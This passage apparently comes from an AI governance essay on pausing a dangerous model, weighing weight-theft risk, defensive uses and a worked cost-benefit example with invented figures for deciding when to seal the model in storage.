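A pause also leaves the model just as useful to a thief. Delaney and Acharya point out that a country wanting to overtake the leading companies, rather than follow a few months behind, has to steal internal models while they are new. Such a country has made no promise to slow down, so if it steals the model, the developer will have given up its own progress while enabling a rival to continue.

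Cyber defence is another reason to keep the model running. Delaney and Acharya suggest using the months before a release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar model. If rivals will soon have the same hacking ability, cutting off access to the model wastes some of that time.

Using the model to build its successor is different, because it undercuts the pause. If the model's agents spend three months designing better training methods, the company can quickly train a model more dangerous than the one it paused to understand. Those methods are also valuable secrets that a spy could steal during the pause. Anthropic's 14-day wait bars this use briefly, but a developer that has paused would need to bar it until the pause ends.

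Safety research can also make a model more capable. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product, and perhaps a better AI researcher. The developer can't avoid this entirely, but it can deny the model's agents access to the code for the developer's next training run. It can also publish methods for fixing faults, since its rivals, unlike the developer, are still training new models and may need those methods sooner.

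Suppose a developer has decided to use its model only for study and wants to know how long to continue. Twelve people look after the stored weights, and the study would raise the number with access to 50. If each person has a 0.1 per cent annual chance of stealing the weights, as in the earlier illustration, the risk of theft is about 0.1 per cent a month with 12 people and 0.4 per cent with 50. The study therefore adds about 0.3 percentage points a month.

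Suppose also that the theft would do 1,000 units of harm and that the first month of study produces findings worth 10 units. The value of new findings then halves each month, because researchers find the more obvious faults first. The expected harm from the added risk is 0.003 × 1,000, or 3 units a month.

| Month of study | Value of new findings | Expected cost of added theft risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
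| 1 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 3 | −1.75 |

The developer should seal the model after two months. A manager might defend a third month by pointing out that the whole project would still have produced 17.5 units of knowledge for 9 units of risk. That is true, but the net gain would be 8.5 units, compared with 9 for stopping a month earlier. What matters is whether the next month is worth its own cost:

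v > (r − s) × L

Here *v* is the value of the next month's findings, *r* is the monthly risk of theft while the model runs, *s* is the monthly risk of theft while it is in sealed storage, and *L* is the harm from a theft. The formula subtracts *s* because someone could still steal a sealed model.

All these figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on *L*. If a theft would do 5,000 units of harm, the added risk amounts to 15 units of expected harm a month, and even the first month isn't worth it. The example also counts only the risk from insiders, but running servers give outside hackers more to attack, which is a reason to seal the model sooner.

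Fixed tools can make a longer study worthwhile. Suppose 12 engineers maintain the tools, the researchers no longer have weight access, and research goes half as fast. With 24 people able to reach the weights, the monthly risk is about 0.2 per cent, so the study adds 0.1 percentage points, or 1 unit of expected cost, a month. The team then does best to continue for six months. The expected cost is 6 units, the same as in the two-month study, but the team gains 17.5 units of knowledge instead of 15.

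The slower study is less attractive if the developer has little time. After two months it has produced 10 units of knowledge at a cost of 2, for a net gain of 8, compared with 9 for the faster study. A developer that expects a rival to release a dangerous model in two months might reasonably choose the faster study and accept more risk.

A rival's release can also change whether a sealed model should stay sealed. Suppose a rival releases a comparable model a month later and the harm from a theft falls to 200 units. Running the original study with 50 people would then add only 0.6 units of expected harm a month. The next three months of findings would be worth 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 units, so the developer could restore access and continue the study, unless researchers could learn the same things from the rival's model.

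A developer that is unsure of the figures can reasonably seal a model early, because it can undo that but can't recover a stolen model. To be able to reopen a sealed model, the developer needs to keep the software that runs it and some of the people who know how to use it.
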